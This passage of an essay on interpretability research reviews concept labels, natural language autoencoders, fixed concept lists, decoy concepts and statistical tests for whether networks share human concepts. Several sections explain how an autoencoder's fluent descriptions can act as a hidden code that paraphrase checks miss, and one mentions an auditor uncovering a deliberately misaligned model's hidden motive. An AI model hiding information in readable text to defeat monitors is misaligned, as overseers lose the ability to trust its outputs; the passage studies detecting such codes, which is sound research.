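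Paulo and Belrose measured an average specificity of about 80%, which implies more than 6,500 false activations per token. Rescaling removed most of them, but it also set many correct predictions to zero. Labels that score well on a detection test can fail here because, as in the DNA example, most false activations don't show up in a balanced test. In a working network, the errors from thousands of labels add up on every token.

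### Missing concepts or short labels?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that the explanations were not specific enough. This is a more modest claim than saying that the network's categories don't match ours and that no label could have worked. Their evidence supports the modest claim, because labels with higher detection scores gave better predictions. The result also depended on how the predictions were calibrated. The researchers had estimated the true distribution of each latent's strengths from 10 million tokens. When they used the distribution on the test passages instead, the rewritten network did better than one with the block deleted. The labels were the same in both cases, so at least some of the failure came from the calibration.

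Llama 3 8B was also a weak judge by current standards. A 2026 model might make much better predictions from the same labels.

Researchers could separate the two readings by varying the length of the labels. If a latent matches a human concept that one sentence describes poorly, a paragraph with contrasting examples should help a lot. If longer labels stop improving the loss while it is still far above what the transcoder achieves, the case for a missing concept gets stronger. But a label of 10,000 words could simply list the cases in which a latent is active, and would then predict well without expressing any concept. Researchers would therefore learn most from a curve showing how much of the loss is recovered with labels of 10, 30, 100 and 300 words.

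The experiment also needs two comparisons that deletion doesn't provide. Giving each latent another latent's label would show how much the labels contribute beyond the rescaling. Testing the predictor on a few latents with exact rules, such as one that responds to a single known word, would show whether it can succeed when a correct label is known to exist. If it fails on those, its failure on the others wouldn't be evidence about the network's concepts.

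### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) does without latents altogether. It turns a whole activation vector into a passage of English and then turns the passage back into a vector. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, presented the method at Anthropic in May 2026. It uses two modules, both adapted from copies of the model under study:

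- The activation verbaliser receives the vector in the place where a token's embedding would normally go, and writes four or five short descriptions of it.
- The activation reconstructor consists of the model's layers up to the one that the vector came from. It processes the descriptions, and a final learned step converts the result into an estimate of the original vector.

If h is the original vector, z the text and R(z) the reconstruction, training minimises the average of:

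‖h − R(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same vector, and training makes the ones with the smallest reconstruction errors more likely.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. To prevent this, the researchers first train both modules on passages that Claude writes about ordinary text. They then penalise the verbaliser for straying too far from that style. After full training on three Claude models, the NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8, up from 0.3 to 0.4 at the start.

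FVE weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, not by how much the network's output depends on it. An FVE of 0.7 could therefore go with a loss recovered well above or below 70%. The 60–80% result looks like the success that Paulo and Belrose were looking for, since all the reconstructor's information about the vector passed through English, but it doesn't show that human concepts can express 60–80% of what the vectors contain.

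The training also builds in human concepts from the start. Claude sees only a passage, not the activations, and is asked to say what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of it. The verbaliser then learns to write the same way. If the network had a category that people lack, the NLA would still have to describe it in phrases like Claude's.

To measure how often the descriptions are false, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check the claims that an NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 made about its input. Broad claims about the theme were right more often than specific ones. For example, when the input was about Korean historical records, the NLA named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. According to a later summary of these results, 64% of claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28% of those about people or things and 24% of those about details. The rate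 of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

Deleting a true claim generally harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, which is some evidence that true claims help more. But deleting a false claim on a related subject did more harm than deleting an unrelated one, so false claims can help too. Both trends were noisy. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, recommends reading the descriptions for themes and checking important findings by other methods.

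There is also good evidence that the descriptions contain information about the network. In one poem, an NLA's description suggested that Opus 4.6 was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to be about a mouse, reconstructed vectors from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then stopped using "rabbit" and ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In another test, an automated auditor had to find the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model without seeing its training data. Anthropic reports that the auditor succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with an NLA and in under 3% without one.

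Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept such results but argue that they don't justify the training objective. A text only has to identify a vector to allow its reconstruction. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first helps explain why a model asked about Dallas names Austin. A false account of what the vector does could score just as well if it led to the same reconstruction. In the poem, the support for the description came from the change in the model's output, not from the reconstruction score.

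### Starting from false descriptions

An experiment from July 2026 shows that a good reconstruction depends little on whether the description is true. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) trained natural language autoencoders (NLAs) on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, and changed only the passages that Claude wrote for the first stage of training. For one NLA, Claude described the text as usual. For another, it had to write related but completely false nonsense. For example, given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages.

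After training, Claude Opus 4.8 judged the claims that each NLA made about 1,000 new texts:

| | Accurate start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE using Claude's passages | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after full training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Although more than 99% of its claims were implausible, the NLA that started from falsehoods ended up reconstructing almost as well as the normal NLA. Training made its claims only slightly more accurate and made the normal NLA's claims less accurate.

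Training did remove text that served no purpose. In another version, every passage ended by declaring that Carthage must be destroyed. This sentence disappeared from the NLA's output within the first 12% of reinforcement learning. Its wording never varied, so it carried no information about the vector, and it took up part of the 150-token limit. A false claim, however, can survive training as long as it varies consistently with the activation.

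Zhang and Turner offer two explanations for why the false start worked. One is that the text still contained a little truth. Claude usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly even when told to write falsehoods, and that word may be most of what the reconstructor needs. An NLA that started with only the final paragraph of Claude's descriptions, which is about the last word, reached an FVE of 0.67. The other is that the falsehoods themselves carried information, because Claude invents different things about different texts.

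The experiment used one fairly small model and a fifth of the usual training documents. Its NLAs made far fewer plausible claims than the one for Opus 4.6, but the Opus NLA had a lower FVE, 0.61. Reconstruction quality was a poor guide to whether an NLA's claims were true, both across these models and between the two starts.

### How readable text can act as a code

Suppose a verbaliser writes "this text is about dogs" whenever the text is about baking, and "this text is about baking" whenever it is about dogs. A reconstructor trained alongside it will learn to turn "dogs" into a vector for baking. It will produce perfect reconstructions from fluent descriptions that are all false.

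This works for any swap of meanings, however complicated. Let π be a rule that replaces each possible text with a different one, so that no two texts become the same, and let π⁻¹ undo it. If the verbaliser writes π(z) instead of z and the reconstructor first applies π⁻¹, then:

‖h − R(π⁻¹(π(z)))‖² = ‖h − R(z)‖²

The error is exactly the same, so reconstruction alone can't distinguish a true description from a consistent code. Only the first stage of training and the style penalty favour ordinary meanings, and Zhang and Turner showed what happens when the first stage favours false meanings.

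Codes can also appear without anyone planting them. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained small NLAs on artificial stories and marketplace scenes with known facts. In all five runs of standard training, the NLAs developed false wording that the reconstruction depended on. One of these codes appeared where the description gives a fact that the network hadn't yet reached in the text, so the description couldn't have been reporting information the network had.

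A released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B seems to have a different problem, which is that its reconstructions depend on the gist of a description and very little on its details. Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims in its descriptions, one at a time, to false alternatives, and only about 2% of the changes clearly harmed the reconstruction. This is a lower bound, because his test also missed most cases of a topic that the vector was known to contain. But the reconstructions held up when he paraphrased the descriptions and got much worse when he masked the main content words, as we would expect if they depend mostly on the gist.

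Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, found a similar pattern in a released NLA for the same model. He used its reconstructor to check which of two descriptions came closer to the original vector. The NLA's own description came closer than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When compared with versions of itself with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", it came closer only 60% of the time. With 35 conversations, the 95% confidence interval runs from 47% to 73%, so the 60% result could be due to chance.

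That second figure is hard to interpret, though, because Denamganaï assumes that the original description is true, but NLAs for this model make many false claims. If the original claim was already wrong, replacing it with another wrong claim shouldn't make the reconstruction worse. A fairer test would change only claims already checked against the conversation.

### Paraphrases and independent readers

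The simplest check for a code is to have another model paraphrase the text and see whether the reconstruction gets worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French, and FVE fell only slightly. Denamganaï measured the damage as a share of the distance to another conversation's description. A typical paraphrase caused 2.1% damage, while shuffling the individual words caused 15.2%. About one paraphrase in 20 caused more than 25%, for no reason a reader could see.

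These results make it unlikely that the NLAs encode much information in their exact choice of words. But an NLA can pass this test even if all its statements are false, because paraphrasing a false claim doesn't change its meaning. For example, if "dogs" stands for baking in an NLA's output, "canines" probably will too.

To detect that kind of code, researchers need a reconstructor that hasn't learned it, such as one trained only on accurate descriptions and never on the verbaliser's output. Dingeto used an independent reconstructor on his artificial data. The reconstruction depended on the coded wording in 53–89% of cases with the original reconstructor, but in only 8–23% with the independent one. The independent reconstruction still depended on the true claims, so the drop wasn't just the result of a worse reconstructor. Anyone who repeats this on a real model should include the same control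 and give both reconstructors some descriptions that are known to be accurate.

Another option is to have a reader answer questions. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, gave a separate language model only the NLA's text and asked it about the original passage. To make sure that it wasn't relying on the general topic, they also gave it the description of a closely matched passage with a different answer. For example, one passage might say that Alice lent Bob a book, and the other that Bob lent Alice a book. At the start of reinforcement learning, the correct answer was typically two to three times as probable with the right description as with the wrong one. After a few hundred updates, the ratio rose to between three and eleven.

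So an outside reader can learn something specific from the text, which a purely private code wouldn't allow. The same study found that between 76% and 93% of the claims in four released NLAs were unsupported or contradicted by the passage. A claim can be unsupported by the passage and still be true of the network, such as a correct statement about what it expects next. In three NLAs that the researchers trained, the descriptions became more informative and less accurate at the same time. A different training objective, which rewards a description for narrowing down the possible vectors and not just for matching their average, reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 84% to 72% for Qwen and from 78% to 61% for Google's Gemma. The descriptions stayed about as useful, which suggests that good reconstruction doesn't require as many of these claims.

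An NLA also needs its own null baselines. One is an NLA with a false start, which reached 0.68 on Qwen2.5-7B. Another is a description written without access to the activations. Zhang and Turner's results already include this second baseline. Claude wrote its accurate passages from the text alone, and a reconstructor trained on them reached an FVE of 0.61. The finished NLA, which had access to the vector itself, reached 0.70. Most of the score is therefore available to anyone who can read the input, and at most the remaining 0.09 could reflect information found only in the network's activations.

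## Concept lists fixed before the features are seen

If a latent is active on apples, pears and plums, a labeller will call it "fruit". If another is active on apples, pears and hammers, the labeller may call it "objects people hold in one hand". Both latents count as successes because the labeller chose the concept after seeing the examples.

When the concept list is fixed in advance, the researcher writes down "fruit", collects passages that mention fruit and passages that don't, and only then looks for a latent that separates them. A latent that fires on apples, pears and hammers scores badly on this test, and there may be no latent that matches fruit.

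### What to register

Even with a fixed list, researchers can try several layers, lower the threshold for a match or drop the concepts that failed. Pre-registration takes most of this freedom away, because researchers put their decisions in a dated record before they see the results. A registration for a test of shared concepts should include:

- The concepts: where they come from, how many there are and how the researchers sampled them.
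- The examples: positive and negative passages for each concept, including near misses, such as "Apple" the company for "fruit".
- The networks, layers and SAEs, with a statement of whether anyone on the team has already looked at their latents. Public websites make it easy to browse the latents of popular SAEs.
- The matching rule: the measure, the threshold and how many latents may count together as one match.
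- Exclusions, such as concepts with fewer than 50 examples.
- The correction for many comparisons.
- The result that would count as failure, such as human concepts scoring less than 0.1 higher than artificial ones.

The number of latents allowed to match a concept matters because a human concept may correspond to several features. For example, a network might have one feature for a capital L and another for a lowercase l, so the concept "the letter L" will fail a test that counts only one latent. But if the test counts hundreds, nearly any concept will pass.

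The correction matters because these tests involve many comparisons. With 500 concepts and 16,384 latents, there are about 8.2 million pairs. Even if no pair were related, about 410,000 would pass a test at the usual 5% level. A simple remedy is to choose the best latent for each concept using half of the examples, then test only that latent on the other half. This leaves 500 tests, and dividing 5% by 500 gives a threshold of 0.01% for each.

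Registration doesn't prevent researchers from exploring their data afterwards. They just have to report what they find that way separately.

### Image concepts and random rotation

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) tested image classifiers against 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, scenes and object parts. The concepts came from existing collections of photographs in which people had marked where most of the concepts appear, so the list didn't depend on the classifiers.

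In these classifiers, each neuron has an activity level at every position in the image. The researchers counted a neuron as active at the 0.5% of positions where its activity was highest, and compared this area with the area that people had marked for each concept:

IoU = area in both ÷ area in either

A neuron counted as a detector for the concept with the highest intersection over union (IoU), as long as the IoU was above 0.04. This threshold is low: two areas of equal size can pass it when only 8% of each overlaps with the other. But a high threshold would have been biased against common concepts. If a concept covers 5% of all positions and a neuron is active at only 0.5%, the IoU can't exceed 0.1. Other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

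Bau and colleagues tested whether any set of directions would match the list equally well by applying a random rotation to a layer of 256 neurons. The rotation produces 256 new directions, each a mixture of the original neurons. It loses no information, and reversing it before the next layer leaves the network's output unchanged. But the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and smaller rotations reduced it less.

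Because each direction had to match a concept chosen in advance, the fixed list revealed a difference that Szegedy and colleagues had missed by eye. However, the network distinguishes the same things before and after the rotation, so the count measures how well individual neurons line up with human concepts, not how many of those concepts the network can tell apart.

The list also produced a believable negative result. One network had almost no colour detectors. It had learned to add colour to black-and-white photographs, so it had never received colour as input.

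The list had gaps, though. In the first layer of one network, people agreed on an interpretation for 57 of the 96 neurons. Other people accepted 82% of those interpretations but only 37% of the labels from the list. The researchers explain that the list had too few suitable colours and textures. In the last layer they tested, people accepted 91% of the interpretations and 71% of the labels. A neuron can therefore fail to match a list even when people understand the neuron well.

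### Board positions

The rules of a game can supply a complete list of concepts. In their tests of chess and Othello networks, Karvonen and colleagues combined the 64 squares of the chess board with 12 kinds of piece to get 768 concepts. For Othello, they combined 64 squares with two colours of disc to get 128. Because these lists covered every square, nobody could leave out an inconvenient one. They also made a list of strategic concepts for chess, such as pins, but chose these using their own knowledge and earlier work on AlphaZero. They acknowledge that their measures depend on researchers' preconceptions.

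Even the complete list described pieces as white or black, while latents tended to represent them as "mine" or "yours", depending on whose turn it was. The researchers therefore used only the positions just before White's move, when "mine" always means "white". If they had registered the original list and tested it on every position, the networks would have scored badly despite tracking the board. A pilot study on another network can reveal such problems before registration.

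The scoring was also generous, because the researchers tried ten activation thresholds and kept the best F1 score. Some concepts are easy to match in this way. A latent that is always active has a recall of 1, and its precision is the concept's frequency p, so:

F1 = 2p ÷ (1 + p)

An always-active latent gets an F1 of 0.33 for a disc of a certain colour that is on a square in 20% of positions, but only 0.04 for a chess piece that is on a square in 2% of positions. This may partly explain why SAEs on random networks had higher coverage for Othello than for chess. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what a meaningless concept of the same frequency would get.

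Researchers still use Othello networks as a test case. For example, *From States to Dynamics* (2026) uses one to study the detection of rule violations.

### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, let users define a concept by collecting examples, such as 30 pictures of striped objects. They trained a linear classifier to separate the network's activations on these pictures from its activations on random ones. The concept activation vector, v, is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary. For each picture x of a zebra, they then calculated how much the network's score for "zebra" would rise if its activations moved slightly in that direction:

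S(x) = ∇h(x) · v

Here ∇h(x) is the gradient of the zebra score with respect to the activations. The test result is the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive. The researchers found that stripes mattered for zebras and red for fire engines.

The method tests whether the network uses a concept, which most naming studies don't do. But even a random set of pictures produces a vector, so the researchers guarded against meaningless results by repeating the training, typically 500 times, with different random pictures for comparison. They accepted a concept if its average score differed significantly from 0.5.

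Checking whether the average score differs from 0.5 is too easy a test to pass. Suppose a meaningless set of pictures has an average score of 0.52, and its scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.1. After 500 runs, the standard error is 0.1 ÷ √500, or about 0.0045, so the average is more than four standard errors from 0.5. The extra runs show that the set's score is stable, but not that it is unusual for a meaningless set.

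*Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) found this problem. The original test had a false positive rate of 100% on the concepts the paper considered, while its alternative, a permutation test, had a rate of 0%. The permutation test randomly shuffles the labels marking which pictures show the concept, then compares the real score with the scores after shuffling. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes another version, which compares the concept's scores with those of vectors trained to separate one random set from another. Researchers are still revising the method, most recently in *α-TCAV* (2026).

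Revising concepts during testing is a separate problem. Someone who keeps changing the pictures until a concept passes the test has fitted the concept to the network, just as a free labeller does. Kim and colleagues count it as an advantage that analysts can "explore and refine concepts as they test hypotheses", and this is useful for finding out why a network makes mistakes.

### London boroughs

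Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. To see how completely the latents covered a subject, they started from lists of things that people have names for. The check had three steps:

1. They gave the model a short text about the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and found the five latents that were most active on the last token.
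2. Claude wrote a label for each latent.
3. A person decided whether any of the labels specifically indicated the concept. "Mid-20th century physicists" would not count, but adding "especially Richard Feynman" would just be enough.

The largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs. The model could list every borough and name dozens of streets in many areas, so the missing latents don't show that it lacked the concepts. Templeton and colleagues expect larger SAEs to find more of these concepts.

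They also checked between 100 and 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Frequent concepts nearly always had a matching latent, while rare ones often didn't. A concept had about a 50% chance of having one when its frequency in the training data was slightly below 1 divided by the number of latents that were ever active. The largest SAE had about 12 million of these, so that frequency was roughly one occurrence in 12 million tokens. A match rate for a list of concepts is therefore hard to interpret without the concepts' frequencies.

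For this part of the study, the researchers chose concepts that a single unambiguous word can express. This made counting easier, but it also made the test easier to pass with an untrained network. SAEs on random networks have many latents for individual words, and a latent for the word "beryllium" would count as a match for the element. Running the same test on an untrained network would show how many of the matches require training.

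### Concepts from an earlier study

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) used concepts that earlier research had linked to GPT-2's behaviour. GPT-2 can complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". A previous study had found that the model does this using which name appears once, which appears twice, and which of the two comes first.

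The researchers built a dictionary directly from these concepts. The vector for "Mary is the recipient", for example, is the average activation on sentences where this is true, minus the average over all sentences. Adding the right three vectors to the overall average approximates the activation on any sentence. Swapping one vector for another should make the network act as though the text contained a different name.

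This supervised dictionary shows how well an SAE could do if it had found the same concepts. When the researchers trained SAEs on sentences from this task, a basic type was markedly worse than the dictionary at such edits, but two newer types came close to it. An SAE with a frozen decoder did much worse, so learning the directions mattered. SAEs trained on general text also did worse.

Because the three concepts came from evidence about the network's behaviour, a failure to match them is more informative than a failure to match an arbitrary list. But an SAE could fail to match them and still reconstruct the activations almost perfectly. With about 100,000 latents, it could have one for every combination of the two names and their order, and none for the three concepts themselves.

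Makelov and colleagues also tried other sets of concepts, which worked no better, and they name the choice of concepts as a central limitation. A registration would have recorded which set was the main one before anyone saw the results.

### SAEBench and RAVEL

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) combines eight measures of SAE quality and applies them to more than 200 SAEs. Two of the measures are directly relevant to whether latents match human concepts. In one, sparse probing, researchers pick the latents whose average activity differs most between positive and negative examples of a concept, then train a probe only on those. The other, RAVEL, is the source of the editing test about Paris and Japan. Its score is the average of how often the intended change succeeds and how well the other facts are preserved.

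A fixed list of concepts doesn't guarantee a valid test. SAEBench is still the standard set of tests, but *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) found that some of its measures don't work. The paper recommends dropping two that measure how removing the latents for one concept affects probes. In some settings, both scores got worse as an SAE trained, which would mean that untrained SAEs are better. One of the two also gave a perfect SAE, built from the known features of artificial data, a lower score than 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

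Sparse probing did better, especially a newer version with 113 datasets instead of five. Chanin tested sparse probing on artificial data with 16,384 known features, using SAEs that had room for only 4,096. One-latent probing scores rose with SAE quality for features that the SAEs had room for, with a correlation of 0.70, but not for single features that they had no room for, where the correlation was 0.01. A good measure should produce this pattern, but one of the two failed measures produced the reverse, with correlations of −0.03 and 0.42 respectively.

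Repeated runs of RAVEL on the same SAE gave almost the same overall score. Chanin couldn't check whether the score measures the right thing, because his artificial data contained no facts about cities. Like sparse probing, RAVEL needs a frozen baseline.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of detecting concepts in a language model and of steering its output. For each of four layers, it used 500 concepts sampled from labels that an automatic method had given to SAE latents. The list was fixed before the paper's own tests, but it came from the features. It can therefore be used to test whether those labels are accurate, but not whether a network has latents for concepts that people chose independently.

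For each concept, a language model wrote passages that contained it. The negative examples included passages that used related words in a different sense. Average AUROC across the four layers was:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference between average activations on positive and negative examples | 0.942 |
| The latent that best fitted the labelled examples | 0.917 |
| Word counts, without access to the network | 0.914 |
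| The latent whose label named the concept | 0.695 |

The last row shows how badly free labels can do as predictions about new text, since guessing gives 0.5. The comparison with word counts is more important for the shared-concept hypothesis, because a classifier that only counted words did almost as well as the best latent. A good match on this test could therefore reflect little more than vocabulary. Wu and colleagues note that the labels tended to describe individual words and miss more abstract ideas.

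SAEs also steered poorly, scoring 0.165 out of 2, compared with 0.894 for asking the model to include the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, attribute much of the poor steering to the labels. They used tags people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and looked for latents active on posts with each tag. With the tags as labels, SAEs steered about as well as a standard form of fine-tuning on several sites, but not as well as prompting.

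Their study also came closest to registration. They developed the method on one layer and seven of the sites, then tested it on another layer and four more sites they had set aside. But they kept only the 50 best latent-tag pairs, so the result doesn't show how many tags had no matching latent.

None of these studies reports registering its test in advance. The concepts in Network Dissection, the lists of board positions and the Stack Exchange tags came from outside the features. The researchers chose the sets of boroughs, elements and foods themselves. AxBench instead took its concepts from the SAEs.

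### Where to find an unbiased list

A good list comes from people who weren't thinking about neural networks. There are at least three sources:

- Dictionaries cover a huge range of concepts, including abstract ones. Many words have several meanings, so researchers should sample meanings, not words.
- Feature norms come from studies in which psychologists ask people to list the properties of familiar things. They include concepts that have no single word, such as "has four legs". However, they favour concrete objects, and people tend to leave out properties that seem too obvious to mention.
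- Object-similarity data come from tasks such as choosing the odd one out of three pictures. Grouping objects that people treat as similar can reveal categories without anyone having to name them.

The three sources have different gaps, so using more than one is better. Researchers should draw concepts at random from each, using a published rule, and shouldn't replace a concept because it looks unpromising. A second team can write the examples without seeing any latents.

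Since frequency has such a large effect, it makes sense to divide the concepts into frequency bands and sample the same number from each. With 200 concepts and a match rate of 60%, the 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points. For a band of 50 concepts it is about 14 points, which is small enough to detect a large drop among rare concepts but not a small one.

### Decoy concepts

A match with a human concept is evidence of shared concepts only if artificial concepts match less well. John Hewitt and Percy Liang made a similar argument about probes in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). A probe that identifies parts of speech might do so by memorising which words are nouns and which are verbs. To measure this, they gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising words. They defined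 a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random labels.

A decoy concept applies this idea to features. It is an artificial category that people don't use, matched to a human concept in frequency and difficulty. Researchers must match the two using properties of the text, such as the number of words in each category and how common those words are. If they matched on the network's activations, they could remove the difference they want to measure.

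For example, take 20 words for fruits and 20 for tools, all equally common. Split each set in half at random. The first decoy consists of half the fruits and half the tools, and the second consists of the rest. The human concepts and the decoys now contain the same 40 words, and every category has 20 of them. The table shows how well different latents would match "fruit" and the first decoy, if they were active on nothing else:

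| The latent is active on | F1 for "fruit" | F1 for the decoy |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 fruits | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| One fruit that is also in the decoy | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| All 20 fruits and all 20 tools | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| The 10 fruits and 10 tools in the decoy | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Latents that respond to single words match the decoy as well as they match "fruit", so a network that has learned nothing gets no credit for them. A latent that responds to all 40 words has a fairly high F1 of 0.67 on "fruit", but it has the same F1 on the decoy, which shows that it doesn't separate fruits from tools. The matching rule also matters, because a probe that can use 20 latents can combine 20 single-word latents and reach an F1 of 1.00 on either "fruit" or the decoy.

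Suppose researchers repeat this with 100 human concepts and 100 decoys. If the best latents average an F1 of 0.45 for the human concepts and 0.43 for the decoys, the matches are no evidence of shared concepts. If the decoy average is only 0.15, the network's latents follow human categories much more closely than arbitrary ones.

Random decoys make a fairly weak test, however. Words for fruits appear in similar sentences, about eating, ripening and shopping. Any system that groups words by context will therefore match "fruit" better than a mixture of fruits and tools, even if most of its other categories are strange to us. A harder test would use decoy categories that are just as regular in the text but that people don't use. Researchers could look for these by grouping words by their neighbouring words, then removing every group that people recognise.

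To check that people lack such a category, researchers could ask them to sort new words into it before showing them any examples. If people can't do this but the network has latents for the category, the network's categories follow patterns in text that human concepts leave out. If the network matches human concepts much better than it matches these harder decoys, that is far stronger evidence for shared concepts than if it matches them better than random decoys.

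### Concepts that are not on the list

The main objection to fixed lists is that they can't reveal concepts people lack. A network could match every concept on the list even if most of its latents matched no human concept. Harder decoys help only a little, because researchers have to think of them first.

To complement a fixed concept list, researchers also sample the network's latents at random, without looking at their labels or at how well they match the list. They include the rare and odd latents that earlier studies left out. Blind raters then judge each latent. Together, the two samples measure coverage both from concepts to latents and from latents to concepts.

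Each latent in the second sample falls into one of three groups. Some match a concept on the list. Others match nothing on the list, but raters can recognise them, like many of the first-layer neurons in Network Dissection. If this group is large, the list is too short. The rest match nothing on the list, and raters can't recognise them either. Any concepts that people lack would be in this last group, along with latents that are errors of the SAE.

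The registration should specify how many latents to draw and how to sort them into these groups. Otherwise, researchers could look at a puzzling latent, think of a concept that fits it and move it out of the third group, which would bring back free labelling.

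## What result would count against shared concepts

A test of the shared-concept hypothesis can produce evidence for it, evidence against it, or no evidence either way. If a trained network scores no better than a baseline, that is usually little evidence against the hypothesis, because many tests would produce such a tie whether or not the network shared our concepts.

Suppose a scoring method gives nearly every latent a high score, so the network and its baseline tie 90% of the time if the network lacks human concepts and 80% of the time if it has them. The likelihood ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.90, or 0.89, so a tie would lower someone's confidence that the network has human concepts from 50% to 47%. If a better method produced a tie only 5% of the time when the network had human concepts, the ratio would be 0.05 ÷ 0.90, or 0.06, and a tie would lower their confidence from 50% to 5%.

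The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if a false claim would probably fail it. Passing a test supports the shared-concept hypothesis only if the test was severe. An ordinary naming study isn't severe, because labellers would have found names for the features even if the network didn't share our concepts. Likewise, failing a test counts against the hypothesis only if a network that did share our concepts would probably have passed.

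Some results are uninformative because two accounts predict them equally well. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model with a neuron that makes it choose the masculine Spanish "el". If every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, nobody can tell whether the neuron represents "doctor" or "male". Only texts about female doctors, or men with other jobs, can distinguish the two. Lee and colleagues also point out that changing a feature often alters several behaviours, and may work on one input but fail on a similar one. Researchers who haven't said in advance what should change can explain away almost any outcome.

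### What makes a null result informative

A positive control is a case where researchers already know the model has the concept. If a test can't detect the concept there, its failure to find concepts elsewhere is weak evidence that the model lacks them. In Karvonen and colleagues' chess networks, for example, the best latents had an average F1 of only 0.48 for the positions of the pieces. A study that required an F1 of 0.8 would have missed at least 40% of these concepts, even though probes showed that the activations contained them.

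The control concept has to be as hard to detect as the concepts under study. SAEs find common concepts more easily than rare ones, so detecting "France" wouldn't show that a test can detect "beryllium". Researchers can make a suitable control by training a copy of the network on a task that requires an artificial category, as rare and abstract as the concepts under study. If the copy does the task well on new examples but the test can't find the category, they should fix the test before using it to draw conclusions about other concepts.

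Researchers also need enough data, because a small study may not find a statistically significant difference even when one exists. To conclude that human concepts match a network's features no better than decoys do, they need an equivalence test, which checks whether the difference is smaller than a margin they fixed in advance.

Suppose latents match 46% of human concepts and 43% of decoys, and the margin is 10 percentage points. With n concepts of each kind, the standard error of the difference is:

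SE = √[(0.46 × 0.54 + 0.43 × 0.57) ÷ n]

An equivalence test at the usual 5% level requires the 90% confidence interval, which is the difference plus or minus 1.645 × SE, to lie entirely within the margin. If the test has passed its positive control, the same 3-point difference can mean different things:

| Concepts of each kind | 90% confidence interval, in points | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | −5 to 11 | No evidence either way |
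| 1,000 | −1 to 7 | Evidence against |
| 5,000 | 1 to 5 | Evidence against |

With 5,000 human concepts and 5,000 decoys, the difference in favour of human concepts would be statistically significant in an ordinary test. The result still counts against the hypothesis, because the difference is much smaller than the hypothesis predicts. Only the upper end of the interval for the difference matters, since decoys that matched better than human concepts would count even more strongly against the hypothesis.

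Researchers should base the margin on the positive control. If human concepts beat decoys by 40 points in networks known to have those concepts, a 10-point margin is a quarter of the expected difference. Without that comparison, a defender of the hypothesis could claim that it predicts a difference of only 2 points, and the researchers would have no basis for rejecting the claim.

### Important features that nobody can learn

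The hypothesis would be seriously weakened if much of a network's performance depended on features that people couldn't learn to recognise. To count as evidence, removing these features would have to greatly increase the loss, which would show that the network uses them. The features would also have to reappear in other training runs and other models, so that they aren't accidents of one SAE, and be missing from untrained networks, because patterns in the text alone can produce stable latents. Blind raters would still have to fail to recognise new examples of the features after a proper attempt to teach the raters.

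A defender can reply that the raters were taught badly, perhaps because they saw too few examples or the examples didn't reveal the pattern. Researchers can give the same examples to another network. If it learns the feature, the examples contain enough information. The raters should also try to learn a specialist human concept that is new to them, such as a term from geology, from the same number of examples. If they learn the geology term but not the feature, poor teaching is an unlikely explanation.

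The feature may also combine several familiar concepts that the SAE failed to separate. A larger dictionary, or another method of finding features, might split it into parts that people recognise. If the parts are just as baffling, this reply becomes much less convincing.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The AlphaZero study is the closest existing example of a learnability test. The published version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), reports the grandmasters' results in more detail. Each grandmaster tried to solve about four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines of play for those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts, without ever seeing a label for any concept.

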